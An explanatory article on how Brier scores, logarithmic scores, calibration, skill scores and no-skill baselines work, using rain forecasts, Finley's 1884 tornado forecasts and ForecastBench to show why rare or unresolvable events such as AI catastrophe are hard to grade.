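# What Brier scores and no-skill baselines can tell us about forecasts of rare events that cannot be checked

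## What does a Brier score measure, and which forecasts can it not grade?

A Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability forecast for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the measure for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Medical researchers now use it to judge models of patients' risks, and forecasting tournaments use it to rank people who put probabilities on elections, wars and prices.

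Some superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, have also given probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, and nobody will ever check some of them. How much a good score on checkable questions should count in judging these forecasts depends first on what the score measures.

### From a forecast to a score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not, such as 0.7, or 70%, for rain tomorrow. Nobody can grade it until the question resolves, meaning someone declares the answer to be yes or no. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, only administrators can resolve questions, and they follow each question's written terms as closely as they can. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, staff at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, settle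 most questions from credible press reports. If the facts stay in dispute, they may consult outside experts or void the question. Both sites drop a conditional question ("if X happens, will Y?") when the condition fails.

For n yes/no questions the formula is:

Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three forecasts, each under both outcomes, give these scores:

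| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

Suppose one person made all three forecasts, and the first two events happened but the third did not. Her Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.0025) / 3, or about 0.058. If the 5% event had also happened, her score would be about 0.358. Because the score squares each error, one confident miss can outweigh many near hits.

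Published Brier scores come on two scales, which are easy to confuse. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance also gives "no rain" 30%, so if it rains, both gaps are 0.3 and the sum counts the same error twice. His version therefore runs from 0 to 2, and on yes/no questions it is double the 0-to-1 version. The ten rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19 by his formula, or 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. GJ Open still uses the 0-to-2 scale, so a 70% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.18 there. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses the 0-to-1 formula, which gives the same forecast 0.09.

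There are further variants. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) halves the sum and flips the sign too. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on one scale and 0.5 on the other, so a bare "0.3" means little until the reader knows the scale. (From here on the scale is 0 to 1.)

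People can change their forecasts while a question is open, so the score also depends on which forecasts it counts. GJ Open scores a person's current forecast for each day they have one, then averages the daily scores. If someone was badly wrong for months and corrected her forecast in the last week, the earlier errors still count toward her score.

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

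Brier was worried about weather forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them and shaded their forecasts to suit. He wanted a score that left no room for this. Whether he got one is a matter of two lines of algebra. Let q be the probability that a forecaster really believes and p the one she reports. By her own lights she will score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q:

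expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change q(1 − q), but the other term, (p − q)², is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes 70% but reports 100% to look decisive, her expected score is 0.30 instead of the 0.21 she would expect from reporting 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

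Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. Hoessly notes that the average gap without the squaring is not strictly proper. Under that rule, the same forecaster with her 70% belief expects a score of 0.42 if she reports honestly and only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she expects a better score if she exaggerates.

The leftover term q(1 − q) stays in the score even of a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. Hoessly simulated this with risks drawn from models of American health-survey data. Forecasts that gave each person's exact probability of being a smoker had a median Brier score of 0.168, while osteoporosis forecasts that were all ten percentage points too high scored 0.064. The worse forecasts got a far better (lower) score because about 26% of the people in the survey smoked and only 7% had osteoporosis, which makes osteoporosis much easier to predict. A Brier score reflects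 the difficulty of the questions and luck as well as the forecaster's judgement, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for forecasts of exactly the same set of situations.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In this form, lower scores are better. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

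The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% and 100%. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores (with natural logarithms) are 4.6 and 6.9. A person who had said 0% would get a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score, and their average logarithmic score would stay infinite however good their later forecasts were.

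A forecaster can give zero probability to an outcome that then occurs and still get a better Brier score than another forecaster. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. But the agency's average logarithmic score was infinite, which means it gave zero probability at least once to an outcome that then occurred.

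The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to treating a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". His objection seems reasonable for rain or small solar flares, but less so for disasters, where a step from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the expected number of deaths by ten but barely changes the Brier score. In an example that Hoessly discusses, an event has a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who says "never" has an expected Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 of one who says 25%. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's expected penalty is infinite and the second's is about 0.4.

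### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good at calibration, discrimination, or both. Her calibration is good if her stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance happens. Her discrimination is good if she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast rain for ten days, two of which turn out wet. Anna says 20% every day. Her calibration is perfect, since it rained on 20% of the days to which she gave 20%, but her forecasts don't distinguish the wet days from the dry ones. Ben says 80% on both wet days and 40% on all eight dry ones. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is poor because it rained on none of the days to which he gave 40%. Ben's Brier score of 0.136 is better than Anna's 0.16, even though he is worse calibrated. Anyone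 who wants to take his 40% at face value therefore needs to know more than his score.

Real forecasters usually fall between these two. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of those at 80% or above. These forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

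That kind of check needs many forecasts of the same kind of event. Merkle and Hartman note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) that the standard ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination generally assume repeated forecasts of one class of event, such as rain or no rain. A tournament with questions about a coup, an oil price and a vaccine does not fit this assumption well.

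### Forecasts that a score cannot grade

The discussion so far assumes that we will learn the outcomes of many forecasts. A question is unresolvable for grading purposes if its outcome is decades away, if the outcome would remove the people who would do the grading, or if the wording is too vague to settle. People can score a forecast of a single event that has no similar cases, but they won't learn much from the score. One forecast can have several of these problems, and "AI will have caused human extinction by 2100" has at least three.

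The simplest obstacle to grading a forecast is distance in time. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored until 2100, too late to help anyone deciding today whether to rely on the forecaster. Records are thin even for moderately long spans. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant found only eight Metaculus questions whose forecasts he could score as they stood five years before resolution. That count will have grown, but five years is still much shorter than the "coming decades" that the discussion was about.

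The Brier score cannot grade forecasts of human extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked forecasters about extinction, but such a question can only ever resolve as "no", since a "yes" leaves nobody to record it. The first line of the algebra therefore loses its term for the case in which the event happens. The remaining term, (1 − q)p², is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. Whenever someone is left to score the forecasts, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score and a forecast of 10% gets 0.01, even if 10% was exactly right. A short deadline does not help, because a question about extinction by next year resolves on time but still only as "no". The logarithmic score has the same defect here, because nobody would be left to apply its penalty for a mistaken forecast of 0%.

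More precise wording can partly fix a vague question. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. People could agree on that score, but it answers a different question, and the country could collapse in ways that a freedom index measures poorly. GJ Open acknowledges this tension and deliberately keeps some looser questions, because tight definitions can miss important ways in which an event might unfold. Before anyone could score a forecast of "a catastrophe caused by AI", the question would have to specify the number of deaths, the period, and how direct a part the AI must play. If the wording still turns out to be unclear, Metaculus resolves the question as "Ambiguous" and gives nobody a score.

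A forecast of a one-off event can be scored, but a single score can't reliably show which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 90%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.01, so the overconfident forecaster gets the better score six times out of ten. Over many such events, the accurate forecaster does better, averaging 0.24 against 0.33. Nobody can observe the 60% directly, even afterwards. Hoessly writes that an individual patient's true probability is unobservable, and that researchers can at best average over similar people. This isn't possible for an event with no similar cases.

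Luck can still noticeably affect a Brier score averaged over hundreds of forecasts. In Hoessly's simulations of 300 forecasts with true chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%, perfect forecasters scored between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Forecasters whose numbers were off by up to 20 percentage points in either direction scored between 0.156 and 0.203, so the two ranges mostly overlap. Scoring both groups on the same 300 questions would separate them better, because they would share the same luck with the outcomes, but a single question would not be enough to tell them apart.

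Elections and wars are also one-offs when examined closely. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by adding up scores over many different questions, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The total measures how well a person forecast that mix of questions, but it doesn't show whether any single forecast was good.

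## How does a Brier score translate into how often a forecaster is right?

A Brier score alone doesn't determine the share of questions a forecaster got right, because it also depends on how confident she was. Two people with the same score can have been right on very different shares of their questions. Some conversions hold for particular kinds of forecaster, and the highest and lowest share correct that a score allows can be calculated. A useful example is 0.086, the score that superforecasters had in early 2026 on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's.

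### Two meanings of "hit rate"

A forecaster's "hit rate" can mean the share correct, which is the fraction of questions on which she put more than 50% on what happened. It can also mean the detection rate, which is the fraction of actual events that she had forecast.

An online guide by meteorologists, *Forecast verification*, works out both from an invented year of daily yes/no rain forecasts:

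| | It rained | It stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 days | 38 days |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 days | 222 days |

The forecaster was right on 82 + 222 = 304 of the 365 days, so her share correct is 83%. It rained on 105 days and she had forecast rain for 82 of them, so her detection rate is 78%. The detection rate ignores false alarms, so anyone can reach 100% by forecasting rain every day.

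Weather forecasters usually use "hit rate" to mean the detection rate. The World Meteorological Organization's *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) lists it as another name for that rate. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, attributed this usage largely to a method that meteorologists had borrowed from research on telling signals from noise. He thought most people in his field still knew the detection rate better as "probability of detection". Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give "hit rate" as a name for the share correct in one section and for the detection rate in the next.

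With probability forecasts, the detection rate also depends on a cut-off. If a forecaster gives a storm a 30% chance and it arrives, she detected it if the cut-off for a warning is 25%, but missed it if the cut-off is 50%. The Brier score has no cut-off and treats events and non-events the same way, so it does not determine a detection rate. The conversions below are all for the share correct.

### If the forecaster is calibrated

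Suppose that a calibrated forecaster is equally confident about every question. She always gives the same probability c, above 50%, to the outcome she thinks likelier, whether that is "yes" or "no". Because she is calibrated, she is right a fraction c of the time. Her average score is then the term left over in the algebra on honest reporting, with c in place of q:

B = c(1 − c)

Solving this for c gives the share correct:

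c = (1 + √(1 − 4B)) / 2

For a score of 0.086, the square root is about 0.81 and c is about 0.90, so the forecaster is right about nine times out of ten.

Real forecasters are surer about some questions than others. A calibrated forecaster's average confidence in the outcomes she favours, m, equals the share of questions she gets right. Her Brier score is m(1 − m) minus the variance of her confidence. For a given score, a calibrated forecaster whose confidence varies more is right less often. The formula for c therefore gives the highest share of questions that a calibrated forecaster with that score can get right.

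In Hoessly's simulations, when the true chances were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasts that matched them exactly had a median Brier score of 0.167, which the formula converts to being right 79% of the time. But someone who knew those chances and always picked the likelier outcome would be right only 75% of the time.

The Brier score also limits how low the share of questions she gets right can be. At confidence c, her chance of being wrong is 1 − c and her expected squared error is c(1 − c). Because c is at least one half, the expected squared error is at least half her chance of being wrong. Her average chance of being wrong across all her questions is therefore at most 2B. With a score of 0.086, she must be right on at least 83% of the questions. She would be right on that share if she were certain about 66% of the questions and leaned only slightly one way on the rest, getting half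 of those right. So a calibrated forecaster with a score of 0.086 is right between 83% and 90% of the time.

### If nobody knows whether she is calibrated

A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% scores 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so her Brier score is the same as her error rate. With a score of 0.086, she is wrong on 8.6% of the questions and right on 91.4%.

A plain yes/no forecast would score the same way if people took it as a probability of 0 or 1. Glahn found a textbook on forecast verification that recommends this reading in one chapter and rejects it in another. Rejecting it seems reasonable, because someone who says "it will rain tomorrow" is seldom claiming to be certain. A forecaster who does mean 100%, and is right 91.4% of the time, is overconfident. If she said 91.4% instead of 100%, and 8.6% instead of 0%, her score would improve from 0.086 to 0.079, although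 she would be right on the same questions.

It is possible to set limits without assuming anything about the forecaster. On a question that she gets wrong, she put 50% or less on what happened, so her squared error is at least 0.25. If she is wrong on a fraction w of the questions, her Brier score is at least 0.25w, which means that w is at most 4B:

share correct ≥ 1 − 4B

A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.086 favoured the right outcome in at least about 66% of forecasts. The share could be as high as 100%, because a forecaster who is right every time can still score 0.086 by being too cautious. Caution can likewise give a forecaster who is always right any score above 0 and below 0.25.

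The next table shows the share correct that goes with five scores under each assumption.

| Brier score | Calibrated, equally confident on every question | Calibrated, lowest possible | Says only 0% or 100% | Any forecaster, lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 82% | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 89% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.086 | 90% | 83% | 91% | 66% |

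(In the top row, a calibrated forecaster says 50% every time and favours neither outcome. The table gives her half the questions, as if she tossed a coin to choose a side. Under the strict definition of share correct she gets none of them, which is why the last column has 0%.)

People sometimes misread a Brier score as an error rate. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, an April 2026 post by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, reported that superforecasters scored about 0.039 on one type of question and the best AI system scored 0.059. The company concluded that the AI's "error rate" was about 50% larger. That would follow if both had answered only 0% or 100%. Otherwise, from these scores alone, the superforecasters could have been wrong on anywhere from 0% to 16% of the questions and the AI on anywhere from 0% to 24%, so the AI could even have been wrong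 less often.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, began to report scores as percentages. The researchers who proposed the new scale, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, thought that squared probabilities meant little to most readers and that decision-makers expect higher numbers to be better. They defined the Brier Index as:

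Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100%

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, a person who always says 50% gets 50%, and a person who is certain and wrong every time gets 0%. The superforecasters' 0.086 becomes 70.6%. (The rounded score gives 70.7%.)

The square root of the Brier score is usually larger than the average error, so the average error here is probably less than 29 percentage points. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave 90% and 60% to two events that happened and 5% to one that didn't, missed by 10, 40 and 5 points. Her average error is about 18 points, while the square root of her Brier score is 0.24, or 24 points. The square root is larger because squaring gives the largest miss extra weight, and taking the root does not remove it.

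Kučinskas and colleagues explain the superforecasters' Brier Index of 70.6% with an imaginary forecaster whose errors are the same size on every question. She gives a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that does not. Each of her errors is 29.4 points, so her Brier Index is also 70.6%.

This imaginary forecaster favours the right outcome on every question, so her share correct is 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues warn readers not to take the index for a percentage correct. In their more extreme example, a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is always on the right side but has an index of only 51%. A calibrated forecaster's share correct is at least 1 − 2B, which is never below the index, 1 − √B, so the index never overstates how often a calibrated forecaster is right. A calibrated forecaster with an index of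 70.6% is right on between 83% and 90% of the questions.

Another reason not to read ForecastBench's figures as percentages correct is that the Brier scores behind them, including the 0.086, are adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, but their index on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, traced the fall to the adjustment. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, then adds back the market's average score over the whole pool of questions. The pool had become harder, so the superforecasters' index fell although their forecasts had not changed. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, Dominus put their unadjusted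 Brier score at 0.083. That is more than twice the 0.039 that Good Judgment had worked out from the April index, so the 0.039 would not have been an error rate even if the superforecasters had answered only 0% or 100%.

### The dispute over honest reporting

The first version of the institute's post mistakenly stated that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, because a better Brier score always means a better index. A reader objected in the comments that preserving the order of the scores is not enough. Multiplying a proper score by a positive number or adding a constant keeps it proper, but other order-preserving transformations may not.

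With a single question, the square root undoes the squaring, so the index is 100% minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. This rewards exaggeration, as the earlier example of a 70% belief showed. If a forecaster has two independent questions and believes 70% on each, reporting 100% on both still gives her a better expected index than reporting 70% on both (about 61% against 56%).

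The Forecasting Research Institute admitted the error. In an addendum dated 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim and explained why the problem shrinks with more questions. A forecaster's expected index depends on the average of the square root of her Brier score, which differs from the square root of her average score when luck can move the score a lot. Over many independent questions, the luck mostly cancels out and the two become nearly equal. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the forecasts with the best expected index were already very close to 70%.

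Many real questions are not independent. Ten questions about share prices may all turn out the same way after a market crash, so averaging their scores would remove much less luck than averaging the scores of ten unrelated questions. Kučinskas and colleagues accept this, but point out that ForecastBench scores each AI model on hundreds of questions from many fields, so a model should gain little by exaggerating.

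The mistake did not affect the rankings. ForecastBench averages the squared errors over all questions before taking the square root, so a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. If it had taken the square root for each question and then averaged, it would have ranked forecasters by their average absolute error, and the order could have changed.

The size of a gap does depend on the scale, even though the order does not. When the institute switched to the index, its projected date for AI systems to catch up with superforecasters moved from March to May 2027. No forecast had changed, but a straight trend line on one scale is a curve on the other. (Events have since overtaken both dates, with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appearing in July 2026.)

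### Equal scores, different records

Suppose Carla and Dan each answer the same 100 questions. On every question, Carla gives 70% to the outcome that happens, so her squared error is always 0.3² = 0.09, and her Brier score is 0.09. Dan is certain and right on 75 questions. On the other 25, he gives 60% to the wrong outcome, for a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 each. His Brier score is also 0.09 (0.25 × 0.36).

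Carla was right on all 100 questions and Dan on 75. The formula for a calibrated forecaster gives 90% for both, and the Brier Index gives 70% for both. Neither is calibrated. The answer has so far been "yes" every time Carla said 70%, while Dan is reliable when he is certain and always wrong when he is not. Someone choosing whose advice to take would need to look at the individual forecasts to see this difference. The WMO guide advises using at least two complementary measures, because a forecast can improve on one measure while getting worse in ways that measure does not capture.

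The conversions also depend on the mix of questions, even for a calibrated forecaster. Dominus found that half of the market questions on ForecastBench had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders regarded them as nearly settled. Suppose half of a calibrated forecaster's questions are like this, and she is right on 97% of that half. If her overall Brier score is 0.086, her score on the harder half must be about 0.143, and if her confidence is the same throughout that half, she is right on about 83% of it. She is right on 90% of all the questions, as the formula predicts, but that figure overstates how often she is right on the hard ones, which are probably the ones people want her advice on.

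The mix matters most when nearly all the answers are "no". *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. The share correct has the same weakness, as critics of an army sergeant's tornado forecasts noticed in 1884. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 towns will flood next year. Eve gives every town 0%. Frank gives 100% to the ten towns that will flood and to ten others that won't, and 0% to the rest. Each is wrong about ten towns, so each has a Brier score of 0.01, a share correct of 99% and a Brier Index of 90%. But Frank's detection rate is 100% and Eve's is 0%. All three scores count his ten false alarms the same as her ten missed floods, although Ebert and Milne point out that failing to predict a severe event is usually far more serious than predicting one that never comes.

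## What would a forecaster with no skill score?

Eve gave all 1,000 towns a 0% chance of flooding and got a Brier score of 0.01, although she knew nothing about any of them. Whether 0.01 shows skill depends on the no-skill baseline, the score that a rule ignoring the individual case would get on the same questions. There are several such rules, and their scores can differ widely.

### Baselines with a known expected score

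Suppose that an event happens on a fraction q of the questions, so that q is now the base rate and not anyone's belief. For a person who gives the same probability c to every question, the algebra of honest reporting gives an expected score of:

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

If she always says 50%, q cancels out and she gets 0.25 whatever the base rate. If she always gives the base rate, the first term is zero and she gets q(1 − q). If she always says 0%, she gets q² + q(1 − q), which is q.

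She could also draw a new probability at random for each question, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her expected score is then 1/3 at any base rate, because p² and (1 − p)² both average 1/3 over that range. That is worse than always saying 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best unskilled forecasts under scores like Brier's give the same probability every time.

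| Base rate | Random probability | Always 50% | Always 0% | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |

A score of 0.01 would be extraordinary on questions with a base rate of 50%. When the base rate is 1%, anyone can get that score by always saying 0%, and a forecaster who scores 0.02 has done worse. Comparing both scores with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, hides this because they both look excellent.

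The last two columns of the table are also very close for rare events. They differ by q², which is 0.0001 at a base rate of 1%. A forecaster who knows the exact base rate therefore scores almost no better than one who says the event can't happen, and on a short run of questions the zero forecast can easily come out ahead of a better one.

### Baselines that depend on the questions

Some simple rules use a little information about each case, so their scores have no general formula. One is to forecast no change, which meteorologists call persistence. Someone who forecasts this with certainty gets a Brier score equal to the fraction of cases in which something changes. In a town where the weather switches between wet and dry on 30 days out of 100, she would score 0.30. If she forecast each month that a government would still be in office a month later, and governments fell in 2% of months, she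 would score 0.02. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that persistence usually has some skill, strictly speaking, but they regard it as a simple strategy that any forecasting system should improve on.

For questions about quantities, such as next year's sales of electric cars, a forecaster can extend the recent trend and say "yes" if the projected value is above the question's threshold. This works well until the trend breaks. Such rules can be hard to beat, and simple algorithms roughly matched the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

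Anyone can copy a prediction market's price and get the market's score. Copying takes no skill, but the price reflects whatever skill the traders have. Suppose the base-rate rule scores 0.16 on some questions and the market scores 0.10. A forecaster who also scores 0.10 has beaten the base rate, but she may have added nothing to the public price, which is also a concern on ForecastBench. Comparing her with the market tests whether she is worth consulting when a price is available. For a question with no market, comparing her with the base rate may be more useful.

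### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known example of a high score without an adequate baseline is from Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, whose critics noticed in 1884 that the share of correct forecasts was a weak measure. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructed his results and the argument that followed. From March to May 1884, Finley forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and marked it correct if at least one funnel cloud passed through the district during the forecast period, usually eight hours.

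| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts (28 of "tornado" and 2,680 of "no tornado"), or 96.6%. He published his percentages in July without comment. In August a letter writer remarked in the journal *Science*, as quoted by Ebert and Milne, that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right at least 95% of the time. In September G. K. Gilbert calculated that if Finley had never forecast a tornado, he would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult.

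Finley was nevertheless a skilled forecaster. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a detection rate of 55%, while the rule of never forecasting a tornado would have forecast none. If he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them would have come true on average. His 28 is about 15 times as many.

Gilbert used this comparison to build a new measure. He started with the 28 tornadoes that Finley correctly forecast and the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. He subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from both numbers, then divided the first by the second. Finley gets (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Murphy traces forecasters' current use of the word "skill" to this discussion. It means accuracy relative to a standard such as chance, the base rate or persistence.

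The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure two months later. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest, and he calculated what share the infallible forecaster must have made to produce Finley's table. That share is the detection rate minus the fraction of tornado-free cases that had a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a different method and got 0.142. Doolittle later called Finley's 96.6% a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

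All three men agreed that the share correct was the wrong measure, but their own scores for the same forecasts ranged from 0.14 to 0.52. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen concluded in 1893 that no single number was enough to judge a set of forecasts. He preferred to look at what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the others. Those two rates are much more useful to a farmer than knowing that 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. Another contributor, Nichols, had pointed out in 1890 that the stakes also matter, because a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast.

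Researchers still disagree about which measure is best. Ebert and Milne favour Peirce's measure for rare and severe events, partly because it penalises a missed event more heavily than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each make six mistakes and are right 98.8% of the time. The one with a single miss and five false alarms scores 0.823 on Peirce's measure, and the one with five misses and a single false alarm scores 0.498.

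But this measure can penalize false alarms too little. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a web page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's measure approaches the detection rate when events are rare. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497. The extra 72 would probably matter more than that to people who have to act on every warning.

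### The Brier skill score

Those measures grade plain yes/no forecasts. For probabilities, the usual comparison with a baseline is the Brier skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, or 100%. Someone who only matches the baseline gets 0, and someone who does worse gets a negative number. Anna was using the base-rate rule, since she said 20% every day and it rained on two days out of ten. Her Brier score was 0.16 and Ben's was 0.136, so his skill score is 1 − 0.136/0.16 = 15%.

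A skill score can change sign with the baseline. If Ben had scored 0.20 on those ten days, his skill would have been −25% against the base rate, +20% against always saying 50%, and +40% against drawing probabilities at random. A claim that a forecaster "has skill" is therefore incomplete without a baseline.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no strictly proper score of the usual kind, an average of separate scores for each forecast, can give all unskilled forecasters equally bad results on average. Under a strictly proper score, a person who believes an event has a 20% chance must expect a worse result from saying 60% than from saying 20%. So when the base rate is 20%, always saying 60% must do worse on average than always saying 20%, although neither forecaster can tell one case from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson value honest reporting more than equal treatment of the unskilled, and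 they suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, which on average is the base rate.

Finley's forecasts do badly on this test. If we read his "tornado" as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is the share of forecasts he got wrong, 95/2,803 = 0.0339. The base-rate rule gets 0.0179, so Finley's skill score is about −90%. That seems unfair, because he correctly forecast tornadoes 15 times as often as he would have by chance.

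### Splitting the score into three parts

A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where Finley's bad score comes from. It splits the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcomes:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate these, we group the forecasts by their stated probability f and find the fraction o of each group for which the event happened. Calibration error is the average of (f − o)² over all forecasts. Discrimination is the average of (o − q)², which is large if the event is much more common in some groups than in others. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), the score of the base-rate rule. Merkle and Hartman explain that uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so a high value doesn't mean she forecast badly.

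For Ben, the two days in his 80% group were both wet and the eight days in his 40% group were all dry. His calibration error is 0.2 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.136, and his discrimination is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16. The table adds Anna and two versions of Finley:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
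| Ben | 0.136 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.136 |
| Finley, read as 100% or 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0339 |
| Finley, corrected to 28% or 0.9% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0153 |

(Because of rounding, Finley's rows do not add up exactly.)

Nearly all of Finley's calibration error comes from the 100 occasions on which we read him as certain of a tornado, when one followed 28% of the time. If we replace each of his two answers with the frequency of tornadoes after it, his score falls to 0.0153 and his skill rises from −90% to +14%. This matches the 0.142 from Doolittle's measure of 1885, because for yes/no forecasts corrected in this way, that measure and the Brier skill score both equal the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

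*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to find the first two parts, using the same correction. Calibration error is how much the correction improves the forecaster's score, here 0.0339 − 0.0153. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts beat the base rate, here 0.0179 − 0.0153.

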